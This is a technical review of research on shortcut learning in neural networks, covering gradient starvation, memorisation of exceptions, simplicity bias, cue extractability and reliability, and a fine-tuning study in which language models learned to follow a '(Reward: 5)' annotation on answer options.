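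Their theorem is about availability in the linguists' sense. Every example of one class contains a first cue, and only a fraction λ contains a second. Neither cue appears in the other class, so both are perfectly reliable. Training stops once the network reaches a chosen confidence on every example of the class. If the network is then given the rare cue alone, its odds for the correct class are at most its odds for that class given the common cue, raised to the power λ.

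For example, suppose the rare cue appears in a tenth of the examples and the network trains until it is 99.99% confident on the common cue, which is odds of 9,999 to 1. The odds on the rare cue are then at most 9,999 to the power 0.1, or about 2.5 to 1, a confidence of 72%. Longer training raises this confidence very slowly, because to be 99% confident on the rare cue, the network would need odds of about 10²⁰ to 1 on the common one.

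The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer, a favourable starting point and classes that a straight line can separate. The accompanying experiment is less convincing as evidence about frequency. Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened all the dog pictures and darkened all the cat pictures in a training set. The network scored 100% on test pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, and they concluded that the most frequent cue had kept the network from learning the others. But brightness was also much easier to extract than the shape of an ear, so either its frequency or its simplicity could have produced this result.

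*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined the effect more generally, saying that one cue starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proved that this happens between two cues of unequal strength when their learning is slightly coupled, for very wide networks that behave almost like linear models. It also showed that the effect can be abrupt. A small network used both coordinates to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. After a slight shift that let a straight line separate the clouds by a narrow gap, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard techniques against overfitting didn't change this.

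The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large raw outputs from the network, so training no longer rewards ever-greater confidence based on one cue. On CelebA, accuracy for the rarest group, blond men, rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty had four settings to tune, but training didn't require knowing which examples were conflicting.

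The paper's other main test, Colored MNIST, is a poor example of a network neglecting the better cue. The task is to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, and the digits' colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of training examples. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour was therefore the more reliable cue during training, and a learner with no information about the test data should have relied on it. At test time colour matches the label only 10% of the time, and an ordinarily trained network scores 23.7%, against 68.4% with spectral decoupling. Spectral decoupling achieved this by moving the network away from the best rule for its training data, which lowered training accuracy from 91.1% to 70.0%, worse than following colour alone.

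When shown colour without a digit, both the ordinary network and the one with spectral decoupling followed colour, but the one with spectral decoupling was much less confident. When a digit was also present, its shape could outweigh the colour in that network's prediction. The paper compares the problem to learning chess from a book in which a red arrow marks every best move. Learning the arrows does no harm in itself, but once a network has learned them, nothing in its training pushes it to learn chess.

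### Memorising the exceptions

A shortcut that is sometimes wrong should interfere less with learning other cues, because the cases it gets wrong keep producing large gradients. In the worked example, after the network has fitted A, 43% of B's remaining gradient comes from the 18% of cases in which A is wrong.

A large network can remove those pushes without learning B, by memorising details that identify each example in which A is wrong. If it memorises every such training example, no errors remain to hold A's weight at 1.39. The weight keeps growing, and the examples in which A is right stop pushing as well. Only the 10% of cases without A still contribute to B's gradient, which falls to 0.0144, a tenth of its starting value. In Waterbirds, every picture has a background, so this remaining gradient would disappear too. This fits the Waterbirds network of the first section, which classified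 every training image correctly and still failed on new conflicting ones.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) uses margins to explain why a network would memorise exceptions to a frequent cue instead of learning a cue that has none. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower the cross-entropy further by scaling up its weights, so many different rules can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Among these rules, gradient descent on a linear model tends towards the one with the largest margin, which is the rule that gets every training example right by a fixed amount with the smallest sum of squared weights.

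A preference for small weights can favour a shortcut, as in this invented example. The core cue is always right and has size 1, while the shortcut cue has size 10. Every example must reach a score of at least 1 for its correct label. A rule that uses the core cue needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. A rule that uses the shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, which contributes 0.01 to the sum, but it scores −1 on each conflicting example. Weights on details unique to that example must then add 2 to the score. If each example has 300 such details of size 1, this adds at least 4/300, or about 0.013, to the sum of squares. With ten conflicting examples, the total for the shortcut rule is about 0.14, compared with 1 for the core rule.

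The shortcut rule needs smaller weights overall than the core rule with up to 74 conflicting examples. If each example had 3,000 unique details, that limit would rise to 742. These numbers only illustrate the trade-off, because the true largest-margin solution mixes the two rules. In this comparison, the result depends on the number of conflicting examples, not their share, so with more data of the same kind, the core rule would eventually need smaller weights than the shortcut.

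The 2023 paper found this pattern in a linear task with a core cue that was always right. The trained model used the shortcut to classify the examples that agreed with it, and overfitted the examples that conflicted with it. On test data where the shortcut's relation to the label had changed, the model did worse than random guessing. Its final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so neither early stopping nor a failure to minimise the loss explains the result.

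Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) had already connected memorisation to model size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. When they enlarged models well beyond the size needed to fit all the training data, average test error fell, but error on the conflicting groups could rise. Based on their analysis of a linear case, they attribute this to a bias towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. If 95% of examples are aligned, a model that uses the shortcut has few exceptions to memorise, and extra weights make memorising them easier.

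The standard remedy, giving the conflicting examples more weight in the loss, failed for these large models. That makes sense, because a memorised example contributes almost no gradient, and multiplying that contribution changes little. Discarding aligned examples until the groups were balanced did work, even though it left less training data. A model relying on the shortcut would then have to memorise half of the remaining examples.

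*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studied the same questions for ordinary training, which gives no extra weight to the conflicting examples. It proved a trade-off between a model's dependence on the shortcut and its loss on test data from the same source as the training data, so some dependence can lower that loss.

### When the core cue is a combination

The 2018 starvation theorem requires very special starting conditions, and the 2020 one requires networks that behave almost like linear models. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof that requires neither. It analyses a small nonlinear network whose two layers are trained together by SGD. Each step uses new examples, so the network can't memorise anything. If it still ends up relying on the shortcut, memorisation isn't necessary to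 explain why.

Each input in the task is a list of d entries, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (exclusive-or, or XOR). This core cue always predicts the label. The third entry is the shortcut cue, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The other entries are random.

Each of the first two entries is right half the time on its own, so the term 2 × reliability − 1 in the first-gradient formula is zero and a linear model would learn nothing from them. The shortcut entry has a first gradient of ½ × (1 − 2λ). A network with a hidden layer can combine the first two entries, but it has to start from whatever slight sensitivity to the combination its random weights contain.

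Early in training, the parts of the network that respond to the shortcut and to the core cue grow by a similar factor at each step. Both also get a fixed boost, but the shortcut part's is larger by a factor of about the square root of d, and later growth multiplies this lead. The shortcut soon determines nearly every answer. Its growth slows as the network becomes confident on the aligned examples, but that confidence also removes the updates that would strengthen the core part. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones as d grows.

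The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink to zero faster than 1/log d as d grows, a severe restriction that affects the conclusion. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept a large enough share of conflicting examples in simulations with 100 entries, the core cue caught up after about 500 steps and the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly. Some hidden units had specialised in the core cue, but others still responded to the shortcut, which the network never unlearned.

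The analysis of this case is only a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit. The shortcut part first settles where the unit's confidence matches the log-odds of the shortcut's reliability, as in logistic regression. The core part then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples on which the shortcut is wrong. This rate is 0.28 if the shortcut is right 95% of the time, 0.09 at 99%, and 0.014 at 99.9%. The time until the core cue takes over is roughly inversely proportional to this rate, so going from 95% to 99.9% makes the wait about twenty times as long, and a developer with a fixed training budget might stop before the change happens.

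The proof covers only a two-layer network and data with one core cue and one shortcut. Both cues are present in every example, so the proof doesn't address cue frequency in the linguists' sense. It shows that training can favour a simple cue over a complicated one even though the simple cue is less reliable.

### How strong must the shortcut be?

A second result from 2026 gives an exact condition for which cue leads at the start. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, assign each cue a strength, meaning how strongly learning from one example through that cue changes the network's response to the others. The core cue is always right. The expected initial speeds of learning are half the core cue's strength and half the shortcut's strength times (2 × aligned share − 1). The shortcut therefore leads exactly when

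shortcut strength × (2 × aligned share − 1) > core strength

This has the same form as the first gradient for A and B, with strength in place of availability. If 95% of examples are aligned, the factor in brackets is 0.9, and a shortcut 1.12 times as strong as the core cue is enough. At 75%, the shortcut must be more than twice as strong. At 50%, no strength is enough, because the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

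When the condition holds, the expected loss on conflicting examples rises at first while the loss on aligned ones falls. The theorem guarantees this only for an initial period of unspecified length, so it doesn't establish which cue the network will rely on when training ends. It also assumes a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear model and has separate sets of weights for the core cue and the shortcut, which real image networks don't have.

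The simplest form of the theorem assumes that each cue is equally strong in every example. A more general version lets cue strengths vary between examples. In that version, the loss on a conflicting example may fall from the start of training if that example's shortcut cue is weak, as when a waterbird appears in front of a barely visible forest.

Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave strength undefined for real images, so nobody can measure it in a set of photographs and use the condition to predict whether a network will rely on the background. They tested the condition on artificial data, where each input was two numbers, one per cue, and report that the network's behaviour changed where the theory predicted. Strictly, for the linear model they used, strength in the theorem's sense is the square of each number. With 95% aligned examples, the shortcut's number would therefore need to be only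 about 1.05 times the core cue's for training to favour the shortcut.

They also used the shortcut's early lead to develop a method for choosing training data without labels for the shortcut cue. The method first trains a deliberately biased model. After each pass through the data, it gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which are mostly aligned, so the model relies more on the shortcut. It then freezes this model and trains a second one, whose outputs it adds to the logarithm of the first model's probabilities. Where the shortcut already gives the right answer, the second model can reduce the loss only a little, so training pushes it towards the core cue.

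The method gives each example two scores, one from each model, by averaging the example's loss over that model's training. The first score indicates how badly the shortcut fits the example, and the second indicates how hard its core cue is to learn. The method selects a subset of the data by keeping the examples that the shortcut fits badly, then using the second score to choose among the others. A new network is then trained normally on this subset.

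With a tenth of the training data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary class-balanced training on all the data. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On UrbanCars-B, where the shortcut cues are in the car's surroundings, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.0% to 84.3%.

Much of the gain probably comes from balance alone. A tenth of the Waterbirds training set is about 480 images, and the full set has only about 240 conflicting ones. If the method finds nearly all of them, roughly half of the subset is conflicting, and the condition above can't hold for any shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi also tested random subsets of the same size, balanced using group labels. Models trained on these reached 92.7% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on UrbanCars-B, about the same as with the method. They did clearly worse on two other datasets, reaching 71.7% against the method's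 83.4% on a version of Colored MNIST and 70.1% against 79.4% on MetaShift, so the choice of examples may have helped there beyond balancing the groups. The Colored MNIST comparison is less certain because the figure for random subsets varied by about 14 points between runs.

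## Why does a network prefer a cue that is easy to extract?

Experimenters have no way to measure a cue's strength in photographs, but they can build training data in which several cues are always present and always right. If a network still favours one of them, the reason can't be how often each cue appears or how often it is right, so the cues must differ in how easily the network extracts them.

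### When every cue is equally good

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They first trained simple probes to read each property from the activations of untrained, randomly initialised networks. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was still easier to read than shape, and shape was easier to read than texture, so the order in the untrained network predicted which cue the trained network would favour. The other cue sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training, even though it also predicted the label perfectly.

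A network may not use everything a probe can read, so this experiment doesn't show which cue determined the answers. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, examined the networks' answers directly. In their training images, colour, scale, shape and orientation all varied with the label, so a network could classify every example correctly using any one of them. In the test images, the cues indicated different labels.

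The networks preferred colour by a wide margin. A plain fully connected network and a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches) relied on it almost every time. A ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten runs from random starting weights gave much the same ranking, and when the researchers removed colour from the set of cues, the networks preferred scale. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although no single cue dominated. These three cues didn't fully explain the networks' accuracy on faces, so the networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled.

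Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking of cues by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. They estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest ResNet that could learn it with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, which was more than any network they tried had. The ResNet preferred the cues in the same order.

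They argue that many more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so if several rules fit the training data equally well, training will probably end at a simple one. To test this, they randomly changed the weights of networks that already relied on a particular cue, then retrained them. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that had relied on another cue shifted towards colour as the changes got larger. The experiment suggests that colour rules occupy more of the space of possible weights than rules based on the other cues, but four cues are too few to establish a general law.

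### When the easier cue is less reliable

An easy cue that is also perfectly reliable does no harm until conditions change. It is worse when a network prefers an easy cue to a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen found an example of this with inputs of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could read the easy cue from the first 16, but the hard cue in the other 16 required an XOR computation, like the core cue in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof. Hermann and Lampinen fixed the hard cue's accuracy at 90%, but the network already preferred the easy cue when it was right 80% of the time. However, the training set had only 256 examples, which may have been too few to learn the hard cue well.

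The two cues in that experiment differ in kind, so it doesn't show how much easier a cue has to be before a network prefers it. Hermann and colleagues built a data generator to control this directly. Each example starts as the two numbers described in the second section, s for the shortcut cue and c for the core cue. The generator picks a label of −1 or +1, then draws s and c from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the label times μ_s and the label times μ_c. A larger μ makes the number's sign match the label more often, and the cue's reliability is the standard normal cumulative distribution function evaluated at μ. A μ of 1.28 gives a reliability of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

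The generator then converts the pair into an input of 100 numbers:

input = a_s × s × w_s + a_c × c × w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions in the 100-dimensional space, and a_s and a_c are the amplifications of the two cues. Doubling a_s doubles the shortcut's contribution to the input but adds no information, because a classifier could undo the change by halving a weight. The best classifier therefore makes the same decisions at every amplification. The generator can also vary extractability by nesting, which means passing a cue through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input. Recovering the cue takes a more complicated computation when there are more layers.

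Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples and averaged the results over 10 runs. The standard network had eight layers with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the main experiments, the core cue's reliability was 0.9, the shortcut's ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, and the two had a correlation of 0.6 among examples with the same label. When both cues were equally reliable, the networks were biased towards the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they were biased towards it even if it was less reliable than the core cue. The pattern was the same at correlations of 0.4 and 0.8.

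One of the trained networks had a shortcut bias of 0.53. This is a large bias, but a network with it can still follow the core cue in most conflicts. In the setting from the second section, the best classifier's reliance was about −0.69, so a network with this bias would have a reliance of −0.16 and would follow the core cue in 58% of the conflicts on the grid.

The bias grew as the researchers added layers, in a test where the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core cue and was right 85% of the time. Two common types of nonlinear unit, ReLU and tanh, also gave a larger bias than linear units in networks with two hidden layers, equally reliable cues and an amplification ratio of 32. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks had relatively little. In a smaller experiment with three runs per setting, the cues were equally amplified but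 one was more nested than the other, and the networks favoured the less nested cue.

### From numbers to photographs

In images, the rough equivalent of amplification is the number of pixels a cue covers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in each image and used the colour of each shape to encode one of the two numbers. The circle was the shortcut cue and covered between one and five times as many pixels as the square. A ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle got larger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards it even when it was less reliable than the square.

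These ratios are much smaller than 32 or 64, and they overstate the amplification, because copying the same colour value onto four times as many pixels only doubles the length of that part of the input. A background may therefore need to be only modestly larger than the object in front of it to have more influence, at least on this network.

The researchers then used Waterbirds, keeping the bird's reliability at 99% and varying how often the background matched the label. As the background became more reliable, ResNet-18s did better on aligned test images and much worse on conflicting ones. The best classifier's accuracy changed far less. The same happened with CelebA, where the networks predicted whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive" and the other cue was whether the person was smiling.

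Hermann and colleagues infer by elimination that the background and the smile must be easier to extract, since reliability alone can't explain how strongly the networks responded to them. Their comparison also holds the networks to the standard of a classifier that identifies both cues perfectly. Such a classifier should always follow a bird that predicts the label 99% of the time over a less reliable background. A ResNet that has to learn what birds look like from 1,200 pictures can't meet that standard. If it often misidentifies the bird, relying partly on the background may be the best it can do with what it has learned. The bias would still come from a difference in extractability, but the mistake would be in how the network identifies the bird rather than in how it combines the two cues.

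Experiments that changed the images directly are better evidence. The networks classified birds on conflicting backgrounds more easily when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. Adding noise to the background or removing its fine detail also made the networks rely more on the bird. These changes did not alter the background's reliability, so they must have worked by changing how easy the cues were to extract. The tests used at least 500 training runs for each type of change. The background's appearance also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

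### A rule for when the easier cue wins

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Training such a network is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from the training answers, giving more weight to those whose inputs are similar to the new one. The kernel is the formula for similarity. For a linear network, it multiplies the two inputs entry by entry and adds up the results. For a ReLU network, it is a more complicated function of the two inputs' lengths and the angle between them.

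The kernel and the data together determine a set of eigenfunctions, which are basic output patterns that the network learns independently of one another. Each pattern's eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns it. The trained network's output is a weighted sum of these patterns. Under the paper's approximations, a linear network has only one pattern, which gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs. A ReLU network also has a second pattern, which gives the same output for opposite inputs.

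The theory defines a cue's importance to the network by how much the network's function changes when that cue's amplification changes slightly, ignoring any change in the overall size of the outputs. With only one pattern, only the overall size can change, so the functions before and after always match perfectly and the linear network counts as unbiased. With two patterns, changing the amplification can alter their proportions, and the effect may be larger for one cue than for the other.

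If the shortcut is the more amplified cue, the theory gives a simple condition for a ReLU network to be biased towards it:

a_s × μ_s > a_c × μ_c

In this condition, as in those in the last section, greater strength can make up for a cue's lower reliability. If the core cue is right 90% of the time, the amplification ratio a_s/a_c must exceed the following thresholds.

| Shortcut reliability | μ_s | Threshold for a_s/a_c |
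|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.06 |

The theory doesn't always predict a bias towards the easier cue. If the shortcut is more amplified but the ratio is below the threshold, it predicts a bias towards the core cue.

The experiments are consistent with this rule but barely test it. The rule predicts a bias towards any shortcut that is right more than about 52% of the time at a ratio of 32, or about 51% at a ratio of 64. Almost any theory in which amplification helps would make the same prediction. A good test would use shortcuts with a reliability of 0.85 and check whether the bias changes direction at a ratio of about 1.24. The pixel experiments come closer to that range, but they used a deep ResNet, and the theory covers only networks with one hidden layer.

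The threshold is also only approximate, because the derivation assumes a very wide network, replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and assumes that the examples of each class lie close to their average. The last assumption fits poorly with an unreliable shortcut. If s hardly varies around μ_s, it almost never falls on the wrong side of zero, so the shortcut is almost never wrong. A reliability of 0.85 requires a spread about as large as μ_s.

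The theory also predicts the direction of the bias but not its size. The network's sensitivities to the two cues first differ at the ninth derivative with respect to amplification. If two cues have equal values of a × μ and the amplification of one is doubled, the match between the old and new functions, calculated with the paper's eigenfunctions, falls from 1 to about 0.9999998. A change this small can't account for a bias of 0.53, so the large biases in the experiments must come at least partly from something the approximation leaves out, such as depth or the limited amount of training.

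### Are linear networks really unbiased?

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* seems to contradict this theory. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, which describes how a wide network trains.) The paper finds that linear networks learn shortcuts faster than other cues and still give them more weight when training ends.

The analysis assumes that the training examples form clusters, with most of the examples in the clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. A larger cluster produces a larger eigenvalue, so the network learns the corresponding pattern faster. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and training minimises the squared error, the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

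weight = share × distance / (variance + share × distance²)

where share is the fraction of examples in the cluster, distance is how far its centre is from zero, and variance is the average spread within the clusters.

Suppose two aligned clusters each contain 47.5% of the examples and two conflicting clusters each contain 2.5%, all at distance 1. With a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.83 for an aligned cluster and 0.20 for a conflicting one. With a variance of 0.001, they are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.96. So the size of a cluster has little effect on its final weight unless the examples are spread out, which is why the paper calls Hermann and colleagues' assumption of a small spread "somewhat risky".

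The two results can both be true because they concern different causes and use different standards. The 2026 paper changes how many examples support the shortcut while keeping the distances similar. Hermann and colleagues change how strongly the shortcut appears in each input. They also subtract the best classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's, which the 2026 paper doesn't do. The 2026 paper's formula gives the linear rule with the lowest squared error on the training distribution. For two classes, that rule points in the same direction as linear discriminant analysis, the method Hermann and colleagues used to find their best classifier. A linear network could therefore give the common clusters much more weight and still have a shortcut bias of zero. If the best rule for the clusters isn't linear, the network may still fall short of it, but so would any other linear rule.

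A better reason to doubt the theorem that linear networks are unbiased is that its measure of sensitivity can't detect any change in a function with only one pattern. Under the theorem's assumptions, the linear network's output is proportional to a_s² × μ_s × s + a_c² × μ_c × c. If the shortcut is amplified 64 times as much as the core cue and the two are equally reliable, the shortcut's value gets 4,096 times the weight. The network would then follow the shortcut in nearly every conflict between the cues, but the theorem would count it as unbiased. The experiments are more convincing on this point because their data are spread out enough for a linear network to find the right weight for each cue separately.

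The 2026 paper also shows that the preference for large margins described in the last section can't be the only cause of shortcuts. Even when strong spectral decoupling keeps the margins small, a linear network trained with cross-entropy ends up with the same decision boundary as one trained with squared error, and that boundary still favours the larger clusters.

Its evidence from real photographs is weaker. The researchers measured how closely the true labels and "shortcut labels" for Waterbirds and CelebA matched a ResNet-18's top eigenfunctions. The shortcut labels matched better on average, but for Waterbirds with cross-entropy training, the difference of 0.015 was smaller than the reported variation of 0.045 across five runs. The researchers had also chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions on test images, so it isn't surprising that these labels described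 what the network had learned.

In one set of training photographs, 95% of the cats were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. A ResNet-18 with random starting weights relied on the shade, and the dark/light labels matched its top eigenfunctions better than the cat/dog labels did. A ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, relied more on the species, and the cat/dog labels matched its top eigenfunctions better. How easy a cue is to extract therefore depends on what the network has already learned as well as on the image.

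### When more data makes a complicated cue worthwhile

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for easy cues by comparing learning to data compression. Suppose someone has a set of images and needs to be told all their labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels, then send only the information needed to correct its predictions. The total cost is

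total bits = bits for the rule + number of examples × bits per label

The number of bits per label is the rule's average cross-entropy loss, calculated with base-2 logarithms. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe but can save bits on each example, so its total can be lower when there are enough examples.

For instance, suppose a shortcut rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 75% of the time, while the core rule takes 2,000 bits and is always right. Encoding the labels takes another 0.81 bits per label with the shortcut rule and none with the core rule, so the core rule gives the shorter total description after about 2,300 examples. This threshold rises to about 6,600 examples if the shortcut is right 95% of the time, and to about 23,500 if it is right 99% of the time. If a network always learned the rule with the shorter total description, it would use the shortcut below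 these thresholds and the core cue above them.

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest possible description of a neural network's rule, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly a network learns the rule. They train networks on increasing amounts of data in which only one cue is informative, and add up the extra loss on new examples until the network has learned the cue. A cue that takes few examples to learn therefore counts as simple. This makes complexity nearly the same as extractability for a given kind of network, so the estimate doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. But Marty and colleagues can still use measurements of each cue by itself to predict what a network will do when the cues appear together.

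They tested the predictions on a variant of Colored MNIST, the low-or-high digit task from the last section, using small networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. In the first test, the digit's shape always indicated the correct label, while its colour did so 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

In the second test, more data made the networks less robust. Shape now predicted the label only 85% of the time, and colour alone was useless because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. A pattern in the last column of pixels showed which meaning applied, so a network could predict every label by combining the pattern with the colour, but it had to memorise 100 different patterns to do so. The networks relied on shape when they had moderate amounts of data and switched to the patterns when they had more. Until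 then, a preference for simple rules had kept them from using this complicated cue, which was very reliable in training but would be useless on images from a new source with different patterns.

Marty and colleagues repeated the tests with different noise levels and numbers of patterns. The networks abandoned colour with less data when it was less reliable, and switched away from shape later when there were more patterns to memorise. Across all these settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks changed more gradually than predicted, because the theory considers only rules that use separate sets of cues, and a real network can mix them. The tests covered only small networks and simple images, since each estimate of complexity requires training many networks from scratch.

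The account may also explain why earlier training helped with the cats and dogs. A network that already recognises animals has learned much of what the core rule requires, so it should need fewer new examples before it favours that rule. Marty and colleagues propose this as a benefit of pretraining but don't test it. Their theory also predicts that the biases in Hermann and colleagues' experiments would shrink with more data, because the core cue there was more reliable. The main experiments always used 3,200 training examples, so they didn't test that prediction.

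## Do networks track how reliable a cue is?

In the invented task from the first section, cue A is right in 80% of the cases where it appears, and cue B in 98%. A learner has to estimate these true reliabilities from a limited sample. Ten examples contain B three times on average. If B appears three times, it will probably be right every time, which makes its reliability in the sample 100%, but a single error would lower that to 67%. There is also a 3% chance that B doesn't appear at all, in which case the learner can't estimate its reliability from the sample.

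A sensible learner shouldn't conclude from three successes that a cue is never wrong. One standard precaution is to start with some imaginary observations of each cue and add the real ones to them. With ten imaginary observations, half of them right, the rule is

estimated reliability = (5 + times right) / (10 + times present)

The table shows the estimates when each cue appears, and is right, exactly as often as expected.

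| Examples seen | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 26 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

After ten examples, the learner rates A above B, even though B was more accurate in the sample. Both estimates start at 0.5, and A's rises faster because A appears three times as often. If the learner uses these estimates to choose when the cues conflict, it follows A for about the first 26 examples and B after that. Availability therefore affects the choice by determining how much evidence the learner has about each cue.

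A more cautious learner, which starts with more imaginary observations, mistakenly prefers A for longer. The estimates cross after about 2.6 examples per imaginary observation, so a learner that started with 100 would prefer A for about 260 examples. This differs from the slow growth of B's weight under gradient descent, which would occur even with unlimited data.

An ordinary network stores only weights, not a cue's reliability or a count of how often the cue appeared or was right. In logistic regression, we can convert a cue's weight into a reliability. When the weights of A and B crossed at about 1.2, the model was behaving as if each cue were right 77% of the time. In a deep network, a cue's influence is spread over many weights, so researchers infer the implied reliability from behaviour by changing how reliable the cue is and checking whether the network's reliance on it changes too.

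### Changing a cue's reliability during training

Park and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They laid a texture over every photograph and varied how often the texture matched the class of the object. In one experiment, they trained only a simple classifier on top of each of six pretrained networks, and another on the raw pixels. They then tested the classifiers on images where object and texture indicated different classes.

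| Texture's reliability in training | Answers matching the object | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 100%, degraded images | 5.6% | 77.3% |

Reliance on the texture rose with its reliability, and most of the rise came between 75% and 100%. A good estimator would also change its behaviour sharply in that range. At 75%, each of the nine other classes has a probability of only 2.8% given the texture alone, so the texture's class is 27 times as likely as any one of them. A clear view of the object could still outweigh the texture at 75%, but nothing should outweigh it at 100%. Park and colleagues didn't compare their classifiers with the best possible one, so we can't tell how much of the reliance was excessive.

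The bottom row separates reliability from image quality. The training images were degraded, but the texture still always matched the class, and the classifier still mostly followed the texture. Degrading the images had not forced it to learn about the objects. When the researchers removed the texture from the test images, its accuracy was 12.9%, close to chance, compared with 65.9% for the classifier trained with an uninformative texture.

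Reliance also depended on how visible the texture was. With reliability fixed at 75%, strengthening the overlay from 0.15 to 0.50 raised the share of texture answers from 18.9% to 34.3%. A stronger overlay makes the texture easier to extract and hides more of the object, so we can't infer a network's estimate of reliability directly from these percentages. Networks can also respond differently to the same data. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits and a perfectly reliable texture, a small CNN followed the texture in 90.1% of cases where the texture and digit conflicted, while a small attention-based network did so in 40.1%.

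Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on CIFAR-10, first with textures of varying reliability and then with a texture that was a strong shortcut. After the first phase, networks trained with a chance-level texture followed it in 6.8% of conflicts. After one pass through the second set of data, they followed it in 82.7% of conflicts, and after 48 passes they followed it in all of them. Whatever the networks had learned about the texture's unreliability didn't last, so a developer can't protect a network by making a shortcut unreliable only at the start.

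### An annotation that marks the right answer

Language models offer a cleaner test because a researcher can add a cue without covering up the question. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. They added "(Reward: 5)" to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" to the others. The training answers were always correct.

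When the high reward was moved to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. Models trained without the notes chose it on 12% to 16% in the main comparison. The nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward" in training, so the models didn't need to know what the word meant. Accuracy still averaged 72% to 78% with the notes removed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

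Jia and Wu then varied how often the note marked the correct option in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. How often the models followed the note rose steeply with its reliability, and the midpoint of the rise came when the note was right about 86% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. When the note was right only half the time, the models answered 81% to 87% of the questions correctly without it. A model that can solve about 85% of the problems should start to prefer the note once the note is right more often than that, so the rise comes roughly where it should. The comparison is approximate because the models' own accuracy fell as the note became more reliable.

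At perfect reliability, GSM8K accuracy without the note was only 32% to 41%. The models had come to depend on the note and had become much worse at answering without it. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy without the note stayed high as reliability rose, although only one model was tested, in a single training run. ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, gave a similar result over three runs. Raising the note's reliability from 50% to 100% increased the rate of following it from 5.3% to 94.6%, while accuracy without the note fell only from 91.0% to 86.0%. Jia and Wu don't explain why GSM8K was different, because its format and training settings differed too.

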